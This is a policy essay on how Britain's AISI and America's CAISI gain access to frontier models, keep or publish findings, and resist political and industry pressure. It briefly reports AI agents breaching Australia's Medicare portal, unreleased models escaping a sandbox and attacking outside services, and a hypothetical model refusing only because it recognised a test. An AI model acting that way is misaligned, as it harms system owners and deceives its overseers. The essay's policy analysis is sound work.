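Evaluators who can only use a model in the ordinary way might see it refuse to attack a water company. With the safeguards off, they might find that the same model can break into a simulated water company in an hour, which would show that the refusal was the main protection. The model's internal activity might suggest that it refused only because it recognised a test. If evaluators had been given access when the developer's staff started using the model, real water companies could have had several more months to prepare. An incident report might reveal that an agent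 running on the model had already strayed into a real water company's network while doing a routine job.

In 2024, AISI could usually only send prompts to models. Its access has widened since then, but it still depends on companies to tell it about models they use only internally.

The five kinds of access also differ in the burden and risk they impose on a developer. An incident report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, whereas a leaked copy of a model's parameters could deprive the company of its main product. A law could therefore sensibly require some kinds of access and leave others to negotiation.

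### The September request

The trouble seems to have begun with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described in its announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations." The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not get the model.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

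Two days later, Politico broke the news that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Both companies declined to comment.

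The official's account of the policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or it had previously let AISI test second but still before release. Letting the US government test first isn't unreasonable in itself, since Executive Order 14409 already lets developers show it a model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get access, and a foreign institute could easily count as one of those partners. But AISI can't do pre-deployment testing if it has to wait until after the launch.

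British ministers and officials spent the following weeks trying to persuade the United States to reconsider. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

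Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had worked "to retain access" and that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico's report had not mentioned Google. It is therefore unclear whether or when AISI got access to Mythos 5.1.

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published.

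### Was goodwill enough?

The developers seem to have been willing to share their models. Both had given AISI early access in June, and OpenAI had argued that month that companies should stay free to share models with outside testers "before or alongside" an American review. Then the White House asked them to wait. Anthropic seems to have agreed, which is unsurprising given that the Commerce Department's letter had led it to switch off two models three months earlier. A voluntary system therefore depends on the cooperation of everyone with power over the developer, as well as the developer itself.

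Voluntary access had caused problems before any White House request. Research Professional News reported that the House of Commons science committee expressed "major concern" on 28 May 2024 that AISI could not get access to developers' future models. Computer Weekly noted that the companies had agreed to testing of those models at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

Britain regained access in under three weeks without threatening anyone, which supports relying on goodwill. The delay also did little damage to AISI's long-term monitoring. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 9% in 17 days, and AISI can add models it tests late to its trend line afterwards. The delay did more damage to safeguards testing, because AISI can't help a company fix a fault before launch if the model is already out, and three models came out on 22 September alone.

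A British law requiring developers to give AISI every frontier model a month before selling it in Britain might well have prevented this. The White House had only made a request, and Anthropic could have replied that it had a legal duty to share. But if the administration had then issued an export-control order like the one in June, Anthropic would have had to break American law, break British law or stop selling the model in Britain. It would almost certainly have stopped selling, and British hospitals and banks would have gone without the model while AISI still didn't have it.

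### The clause in the cyber bill

The British government used to favour a law on frontier AI. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the government's promises to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing. But the statutory footing was meant to strengthen, not replace, AISI's voluntary work with developers.

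Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords.

Accounts of the amendment differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article on the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. The two accounts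 are compatible if the government has a modest purpose but has drafted a broad power to achieve it.

Smith explains that a developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. This would be an awkward basis for pre-deployment testing, because no energy company depends on a model before its release. Ministers might still be able to reach a new model if its developer's older models are already in use. Much will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to write after consulting industry, so the clause won't give AISI a right of access to models soon.

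Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably left Monday 26 October as the only real chance to debate it. The complaint is fair because the power is so broad, and it is more serious if ministers can fill in the important details later.

She also worries that companies might delay or withhold their models rather than accept British rules, because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer. She cites GovAI's finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence against a testing law than they look, because Britain had no dedicated AI law to explain its 7%, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher despite the AI Act. But a single delay could matter a lot if the model were the best available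 tool for finding flaws in British software.

### What MPs want

In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, then set out what British law lacks. The committee praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessment differs from a public one.

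The committee lists ten gaps. Several concern access: AISI has no statutory right to models, no law requires developers to report AI incidents, and controls on companies' internal use of models are insufficient. Others go well beyond access, such as the lack of power to halt a deployment. Parliament could fill the access gaps without creating a power to halt deployments, and would probably find that easier to agree on.

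The committee also concedes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. It wants international cooperation and a global convention on AI safety as well as domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027. Burnham wants an international agreement before he introduces an AI bill. Narayan sounded more willing to act at home in October, when he promised in a Cabinet Office press release to "legislate wherever necessary".

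### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Two American states have gone further than Britain on incident reporting. California's SB 53, which is in force, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives a government evaluator the right to test a model.

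An incident in Australia shows the potential and limits of such duties. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

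If OpenAI had discovered the breach in June and been required to tell Australia within 72 hours, officials could have acted about three months earlier to close the hole and check what the agent had seen. Other governments could have benefited too. After learning that an agent had broken into a government health portal, AISI might have reconsidered open internet access before its own cyber test went wrong in late July.

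But a 72-hour limit starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a reporting duty needs a duty to monitor agents alongside it. The law also has to define an incident broadly enough. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. And a report under SB 53 goes to an office in California, which would not have helped Australia unless that office passed it on.

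Britain's cyber bill may do better on this last point, but only for some countries. Telecompaper reports that the government has also promised to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the restriction as reported, Britain could warn Australia about an incident but not Japan, Singapore or Kenya, although all three test models with AISI in the international network. The restriction makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but Britain should be able to send more countries a short warning that an agent has started breaking into health portals.

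### OpenAI's blueprint

In the United States, one developer has proposed compulsory testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes making CAISI a permanent body with funding set by Congress, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

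CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Under the blueprint, developers would also report critical safety incidents involving deployed models and share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments. Limiting the incident-reporting duty to deployed models leaves a gap. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox and attacked outside services, and a company could argue that those models had not been deployed.

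Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line response to the blueprint. Khan argues that the compulsory test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because when CAISI is too busy, the model is released anyway. She describes the arrangement as closer to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) than to a real gate on releases.

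CAISI may have too few staff to evaluate every model before a deadline. If a full evaluation took ten people four weeks, its 30 or so staff could do three at once, provided they did nothing else. Two companies launched three models on a single day in September. With a four-week deadline, a third company could have submitted a model that week and released it untested without breaking any rule. A company that expected a bad result might deliberately submit its model in a busy week.

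But OpenAI has good reasons to want a deadline. Within a month of publishing the blueprint, it had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with no published criteria for ending the delay. Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never finishing the test. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer whose model came out untested would still need a test before selling it to the government. This partly weakens Khan's objection.

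Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline, instead of automatic permission. That seems a better rule, as long as CAISI can extend only once and the time limit starts when the developer has supplied everything the testers need. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly. But a developer could still release a model that had failed a completed test, and Khan points out that publishing the findings or suing afterwards can't undo a catastrophe. She contrasts the blueprint with a plan Anthropic published eight days later that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

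The timing of the new law could also leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same frontier risks once the federal system is in place. Khan warns that Congress could abolish SB 53's working rules years before anyone has built the tests to replace them. Definitions alone may take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and by June 2026 the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is running.

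### What a law could spoil

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much OpenAI shared with AISI in 2025, even the reasoning of its safety monitors. A legislator listing what companies must share in 2023 would be unlikely to have thought of all of it. Under a legal duty, the company's lawyers might have refused any request that wasn't on the list.

Voluntary access is also quick to arrange and easy to change. AISI and a developer can agree on a new kind of test in a meeting, while the British clause still needs consultation and secondary legislation before it has any effect. Voluntary agreements also let a British institute examine American models without Britain ordering an American company to hand over its most valuable technology.

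The last of these arguments became much weaker in September, when voluntary access failed because it crossed a border. The argument from candour is stronger, but a law can set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. Companies also don't always volunteer enough, as the EU's AI Office found before it used its power in October to demand information. Voluntary access also puts the most cooperative company at a disadvantage, because a developer that gives testers a month before launch may fall weeks behind a rival that gives them two days.

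Governments should start by requiring companies to report incidents and the date they begin using their most capable model internally. These rules don't require companies to hand over a model, so they put little burden on companies and are unlikely to cause a dispute between governments. Developers might write more guarded reports if they feared punishment, so the law should penalise late or false reports more heavily than honest reports of failure.

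Compulsory testing before release should mainly be the responsibility of the developer's home country, because its government can enforce it without driving the company away. The United States could do this through CAISI if it paid for enough testers. Access to model internals is best left to negotiation for now, because the methods for reading them are changing quickly and a leak would be very damaging.

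Britain's most useful protection would be a written agreement with Washington that lets AISI test American models at the same time as CAISI. A British legal right to access could support that agreement and give developers a reason to resist an informal request. The Telegraph reported in October that the White House had dropped its objection, but the White House could object again with the next model.

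## Who should see the findings and direct the institute?

A written agreement with Washington would help AISI get models to test, but it would not settle who sees the results. In 2026, the White House stopped CAISI's public reports on models, removed its new director and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy and political control reinforce each other, because officials can much more easily soften a finding that nobody outside the government can read.

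### Which findings are dangerous to publish?

America's road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data, as ABC News notes. Unlike crash-test scores, some AI test results would help an attacker.

| Finding | Risk of publishing it | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Anyone could copy it | The developer at once, and the public in general terms after a fix |
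| Test questions about weapons | They may reveal which steps are hard, and developers could train on them | Testers with security clearance |
| A flaw the model found in real software | Attackers could exploit it before users update | The software's maker at once, and everyone after a patch |
| Which models have the weakest safeguards | Attackers would choose those models | Developers at once, and the public after a fixed delay |
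| A released model's overall cyber score | Small, since attackers can try the model themselves | Everyone |
| Which models the institute tested, and for how long | Almost none after launch | Everyone |

A hospital deciding how urgently to repair its systems mostly needs the overall score. It doesn't need the jailbreak.

An institute has options between full publication and secrecy. It can publish a summary, such as "we found one universal jailbreak in 40 hours, and the developer fixed it before release". It can also brief legislators privately or delay the full report. A delay needs a fixed end date, or outsiders can't tell a late report from a suppressed one.

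The institute can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day it finishes. This is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing even one word would produce a different string. When the report comes out a year later, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that nobody has edited it.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

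The Journal expected CAISI to continue testing models and working with other agencies. It also reported that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between offices, as well as security concerns, may therefore have contributed to the halt.

The White House says it finished the order's testing framework by the deadline of 1 August, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing. Some of its work has come out since June, including the joint finding with AISI that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed American ones. The rule, if there is one, may be that the public can read about Chinese models but not American ones. That would make little sense as a security measure, since an attacker can use either.

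One objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise is vital and that adversaries may try to steal American technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

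### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's cyber benchmark secret. It does not require the White House to publish the voluntary framework for testing models, and the White House has chosen not to.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported the same day that an official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

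The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

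The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and quickly received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The pages still showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

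The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office. In September, the same office had asked developers not to give AISI new models before the US government had tested them, and Cairncross had helped to stop CAISI's reports. The office therefore helped limit the information about American models available to the public, a court case and an ally.

### How much secrecy does security require?

Some secrecy is justified. The benchmark itself should stay secret, and so should details of how agencies store unreleased models, which would help spies. Companies may also be more candid in private, since developers don't want rivals to read about the flaws in an unfinished model.

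But these reasons apply to only part of the framework. Axios expected it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. A rule about how long the government may keep a model, for example, would not help a hacker, but a start-up that wasn't invited to the August meeting would want to know it. Allied governments would want to know whether they can be "trusted partners" with early access to models. Forlini could not determine whether the reason for secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts or something else.

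Even a developer may learn little about its own model's result. Budd's letter notes that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which test it had "failed", so it could not point out a mistake.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy invites corruption and leads to avoidable mistakes.

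Mistakes are the easier problem to solve. Suppose a benchmark contains a scoring error, and each expert who studies it has a 20% chance of noticing. Three officials would catch the error about 49% of the time, ten experts 89% of the time and twenty 99% of the time. Real experts tend to overlook the same things, so adding more of them would help less than these figures suggest. Still, a review by ten outsiders with security clearances could provide much of the benefit of publishing the test questions while keeping them secret.

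This approach works less well against corruption. If an official gave a friendly company an easier test, a cleared expert might notice but be forbidden to say so in public. At a minimum, the public needs to know the procedure and who made each decision.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The fight over who runs CAISI began before its reports were halted. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started the job, according to Transformer. Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic.

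The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding, and that an official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

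The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

Burns's background could have been a legitimate concern, since the head of CAISI oversees tests of Anthropic's models. But the usual remedy is for the person to sell any shares in the old employer and stay out of decisions about it. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, is still CAISI's head of AI safety. Burns's removal looks more like a result of the government's quarrel with Anthropic than the application of a rule.

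It also signaled to later directors that their job was insecure. Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, stayed for three months. Since July, the director of NIST has also run CAISI, and Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that it still had no permanent head. An acting director with another full-time job is badly placed to resist pressure from the White House.

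### Should the institute be close to the head of government?

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story doesn't name the White House office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The evidence is therefore limited, but the request would fit the administration's other efforts to control CAISI.

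Closeness to the head of government can give an institute more influence. Transformer argues that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, and cites its personal connections. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director in 2025. AISI's directors warned Burnham about loss of control in November 2026, and he raised the danger with MPs the next day. By contrast, CAISI's tests of Fable seem to have had little influence on the June recall.

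An institute can have this kind of access without letting politicians control its findings. It could send its finished report to the prime minister and the relevant minister on the same day, and keep a record of any changes they request. An informal arrangement like CAISI's is worrying partly because it may leave no record of those requests.

Political control over publication can mislead the public even if nobody alters the reports. Suppose an institute writes ten reports, each on a different model, and four are alarming. If ministers publish all six reassuring reports but only two of the alarming ones, the public would conclude that 25% of the models are worrying, when the true figure is 40%.

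AISI is exposed to this problem too. Burnham published the directors' letter, but no law required it, and a prime minister seeking an AI company's investment might have withheld it. It would be safer to set a publication date before testing starts and to let ministers delay a report only by giving a security reason in writing.

### Dependence on developers

An institute that is free from political pressure may still be too close to the companies it tests. Many of the people who can do this work learned it at AI companies. Some will want to go back, which gives them a reason not to annoy a potential employer such as OpenAI while they are testing its models.

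Banning everyone with industry experience would leave few good testers. A better rule would require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and sit out tests of a recent employer's models. Suppose six people can run the hardest biological tests, two from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If each sits out tests of their former employer's models for a year, four can still test each company's models. A waiting period before staff can join a company whose models they have tested would also help, but a long one would make recruiting harder.

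Fear of losing access is a harder problem because the whole institute shares it. Publication can make it worse, since a company that accepts harsh criticism in private may stop cooperating if the same criticism appears in the newspapers. An institute can reduce this risk by agreeing on the same publication terms with every developer before testing begins. It should also publish the dates when it requested and received each model, so that the public can see if a company cuts off access after a bad report. In September 2026, the British public learned from Politico, not from AISI, that the White House had asked developers to hold back models.

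Companies can also influence an institute through its government. Rozen reports that Sam Altman visited the White House to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models in the week before officials announced the completed framework. The visit wasn't improper, since the order tells agencies to work with developers, but outsiders can't judge whether such meetings improved the rules or just made them easier for OpenAI.

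OpenAI's call for more CAISI funding is welcome if it leads to more staff, but an institute shouldn't depend on the companies it tests to lobby for its budget.

### Checking the NSA's work

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to the order's system. Under the first, federally funded research centres appointed by the Pentagon would check the classified benchmark. Candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

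The centres depend on the government's money rather than developers'. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships do help with speed and secrecy. But a centre sponsored by the Pentagon might hesitate to tell it that the benchmark from the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was wrong. This remedy should therefore work better against honest errors than against political pressure.

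The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and then reviewing only a sample of the NSA's decisions.

Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, a partner might have to run a service that many people depend on, such as a power grid, and be able to repair its systems quickly and protect the model from theft.

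A bank with early access to a model can spend a month before release using it to find and fix flaws in the bank's own systems. That makes it safer than a competitor without access, and it might tell its customers so. Without public criteria for early access, officials could give that advantage to friends, and a bank they turned down couldn't show that the decision was unfair. Publishing the criteria would take little effort and reveal nothing about how to attack anyone, so it probably offers the most benefit for the effort of any of the remedies.

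### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) mainly addresses the influence of developers. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and decide which auditor examines which model. The federal government would oversee it.

The last of these functions matters most. Suppose three out of ten auditors are lenient. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one every time. If the clearinghouse chooses at random, the company has a 30% chance of getting a lenient auditor for one model, and less than a 3% chance of getting one for three models in a row. Auditors would also have less reason to be lenient, because pleasing a company would not win them its next audit.

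Because the fees are voluntary, a company that dislikes its results can stop paying. The clearinghouse as a whole may therefore face the pressure that its individual auditors no longer face. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies that join to commit to several years of fees in advance.

The clearinghouse also wouldn't solve the problem of political control, since whoever oversees it could pressure it. The Federation itself says that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have placed new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

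### Fixed terms and reports to the legislature

The *Slaughter* case concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It makes a fixed term for CAISI's director less promising, because a court might not let Congress stop a president from ending the term early.

Congress could instead require the government to give written reasons 30 days before removing a director. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies, already have this protection, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving the notice. The rule would make removing a director more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it. Fall resigned, which a fixed term could not have prevented either.

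Britain has more freedom here, because Parliament could give AISI's director a five-year term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. That would be worth doing if AISI gets a statute, though a term that long could protect a director who was bad at the job.

Regular reports to the legislature look more useful in both countries. In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. If the law had required CAISI to report to Congress, Congress would not have had to ask. British MPs had trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI that summer.

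A law could require the institute to send legislators a report every six months, with a public part and a secret annex. The public part would list the models tested, the dates of access, the number of serious flaws the institute found and how many the developers fixed. The annex would contain the dangerous details and any finding that ministers had changed or held back. The annex could go to the congressional intelligence committees in the United States and, in Britain, to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see secret material.

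Legislators can't easily tell whether a cyber benchmark is any good, and those who read the annex couldn't discuss it in public. They would need a few technical advisers with security clearances, perhaps from the research centres that the Federation wants to check the benchmark. But even a legislator who understood none of the tests could see that a report was missing and ask the director to say who had stopped it.

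## What is gained and lost when the mandate is limited to defence?

Officials usually justify keeping AI test results secret on grounds of national security, and security is also what governments increasingly want their institutes to work on. Supporters call such a mandate "defensive", but the word can mean three separate limits:

- The body works only on security threats, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and leaves other harms to someone else.
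- The body builds nothing that its government could use to attack anyone.
- The body can't stop or delay the development or release of a model.

A government can adopt any of these limits without the others.

| Body | Only security threats? | No offensive capability? | No power to restrict models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI before February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AISI since February 2025 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
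| EU AI Office | No | Yes | No |
| US National Security Agency | Yes | No | Yes (it designates covered models, but developers cooperate voluntarily) |
| US export-control bureau | Mostly | Yes | No |

The officials who ordered the recall of Fable in June 2026 had a defensive aim, to keep a hacking tool away from attackers, but they pursued it with one of the most restrictive orders a government has given an AI company. A developer told that a new institute will be "purely defensive" therefore still needs to know which of the limits its mandate contains.

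### The Hoover paper

The fullest case for a defensive agenda comes from Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Its four authors include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They observed that most "AI safety" work at the time meant checking companies' products. Governments, they argued, also had to prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models. They gave governments four missions:

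- Assess the threats. These include attacks by hostile states or criminals, perhaps using models quite unlike any company's product, and loss of control of a highly capable model.
- Create countermeasures, which will probably rely on advanced AI too.
- Prepare society for new dangers, for example by strengthening cyber security and protection against pandemics.
- Cope with uncertainty about where the technology is going, by keeping an independent ability to evaluate the worst risks.

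Zelikow and colleagues want to keep the people who assess threats separate from regulators, because the assessors would see companies' secrets and work for several allied countries at once, while each country regulates for itself. They also think assessors should describe the risks and leave elected governments to weigh them against the benefits.

The essay is much less restrained about offensive capability. It proposes that governments and companies develop models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". It compares this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories. Building such a model could help governments design countermeasures and recognise the signs that someone else is building one. Zelikow and colleagues call the work a morally challenging necessity.

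A model trained to attack power grids could attack anyone's, even if its purpose is defensive. A ban on offensive capability therefore can't depend only on what a tool can do, or it would also rule out ordinary security testing. Banks hire firms to break into their computers, and this is acceptable because the bank has agreed to it and gets the list of flaws afterwards.

A mandate could apply the same test by requiring the institute to attack only simulated systems or systems whose owners had agreed, report every flaw to someone who could fix it, and keep its tools away from agencies that attack foreign networks. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because GCHQ and the NSA each combine cyber defence with spying on foreign systems.

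### What AISI stopped doing

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

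Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which was largely true. Most of its best-known testing already concerned security, and it kept working on loss of control. The new scope was fairly loose, since the Trends Report ten months later still covered how persuasive models are. But an announcement was enough to remove bias, which had been part of the founding scope.

By September 2026, the new scope seemed settled. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described AISI's purpose as understanding capabilities and risks, helping developers strengthen security and alignment, and giving the government independent evidence. The minister did not mention bias or job losses.

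### From a warning to a patch or a vaccine

An institute's discovery of a dangerous capability protects people only if someone acts on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for getting such warnings to the right people. The paper uses "dual-use capability" to mean an AI ability that could seriously threaten public safety but may also be useful for defence.

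They borrowed the idea from the way security researchers report software flaws, which is to tell the people who can fix the flaw before telling the public. It has three roles:

1. A finder, such as a developer, a government tester or an outside researcher, notices the capability and reports it.
2. A coordinator inside the government collects the reports and passes on the important ones.
3. Defenders, meaning the agencies responsible for that kind of threat, investigate and prepare.

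In one of the paper's two scenarios, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyber-attacks, and the government and developers use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an open-source biological design tool improves at designing pathogens, and the government tracks progress and gradually develops countermeasures. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer, so a biological warning has to come much earlier to be equally useful.

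O'Brien and colleagues also found four gaps in the American system of 2024. Evaluations were weak, finders had reasons not to report, the government could make only limited use of the reports it received, and no one was clearly responsible for some newer risks, such as deception by models. The existing reporting duty rested on the Biden order that Trump later rescinded. Unclear definitions were also a problem, because companies that don't know what counts as dangerous may report everything to avoid blame and overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports.

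The United States now has something like a coordinator for cyber security. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse finds and confirms flaws in software, decides which ones to fix first and helps distribute the patches. It also keeps different teams from scanning the same software. Companies take part voluntarily.

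The clearinghouse deals with flaws in programs, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with new abilities in models. If the clearinghouse learns of a flaw in a hospital billing program, it can get that flaw fixed. If AISI or CAISI finds that new models can break into almost any older billing program, hospitals may have to replace their programs, and they need to know long before anyone has a list of individual flaws. The order doesn't clearly assign anyone to give that kind of warning.

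The order also does not require the clearinghouse to get every flaw fixed, and it does not forbid the NSA from keeping flaws for its own use. The United States has a separate process for deciding when agencies may keep flaws secret, but companies might share more if the clearinghouse promised not to keep any secret.

The order does include help for the weakest defenders. It directs the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

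### What Britain is paying for

Britain has put more detail, and published more figures, on its defensive programmes. In September, Narayan told Parliament that the Defence Investment Plan included £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The next month HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced larger sums:

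| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
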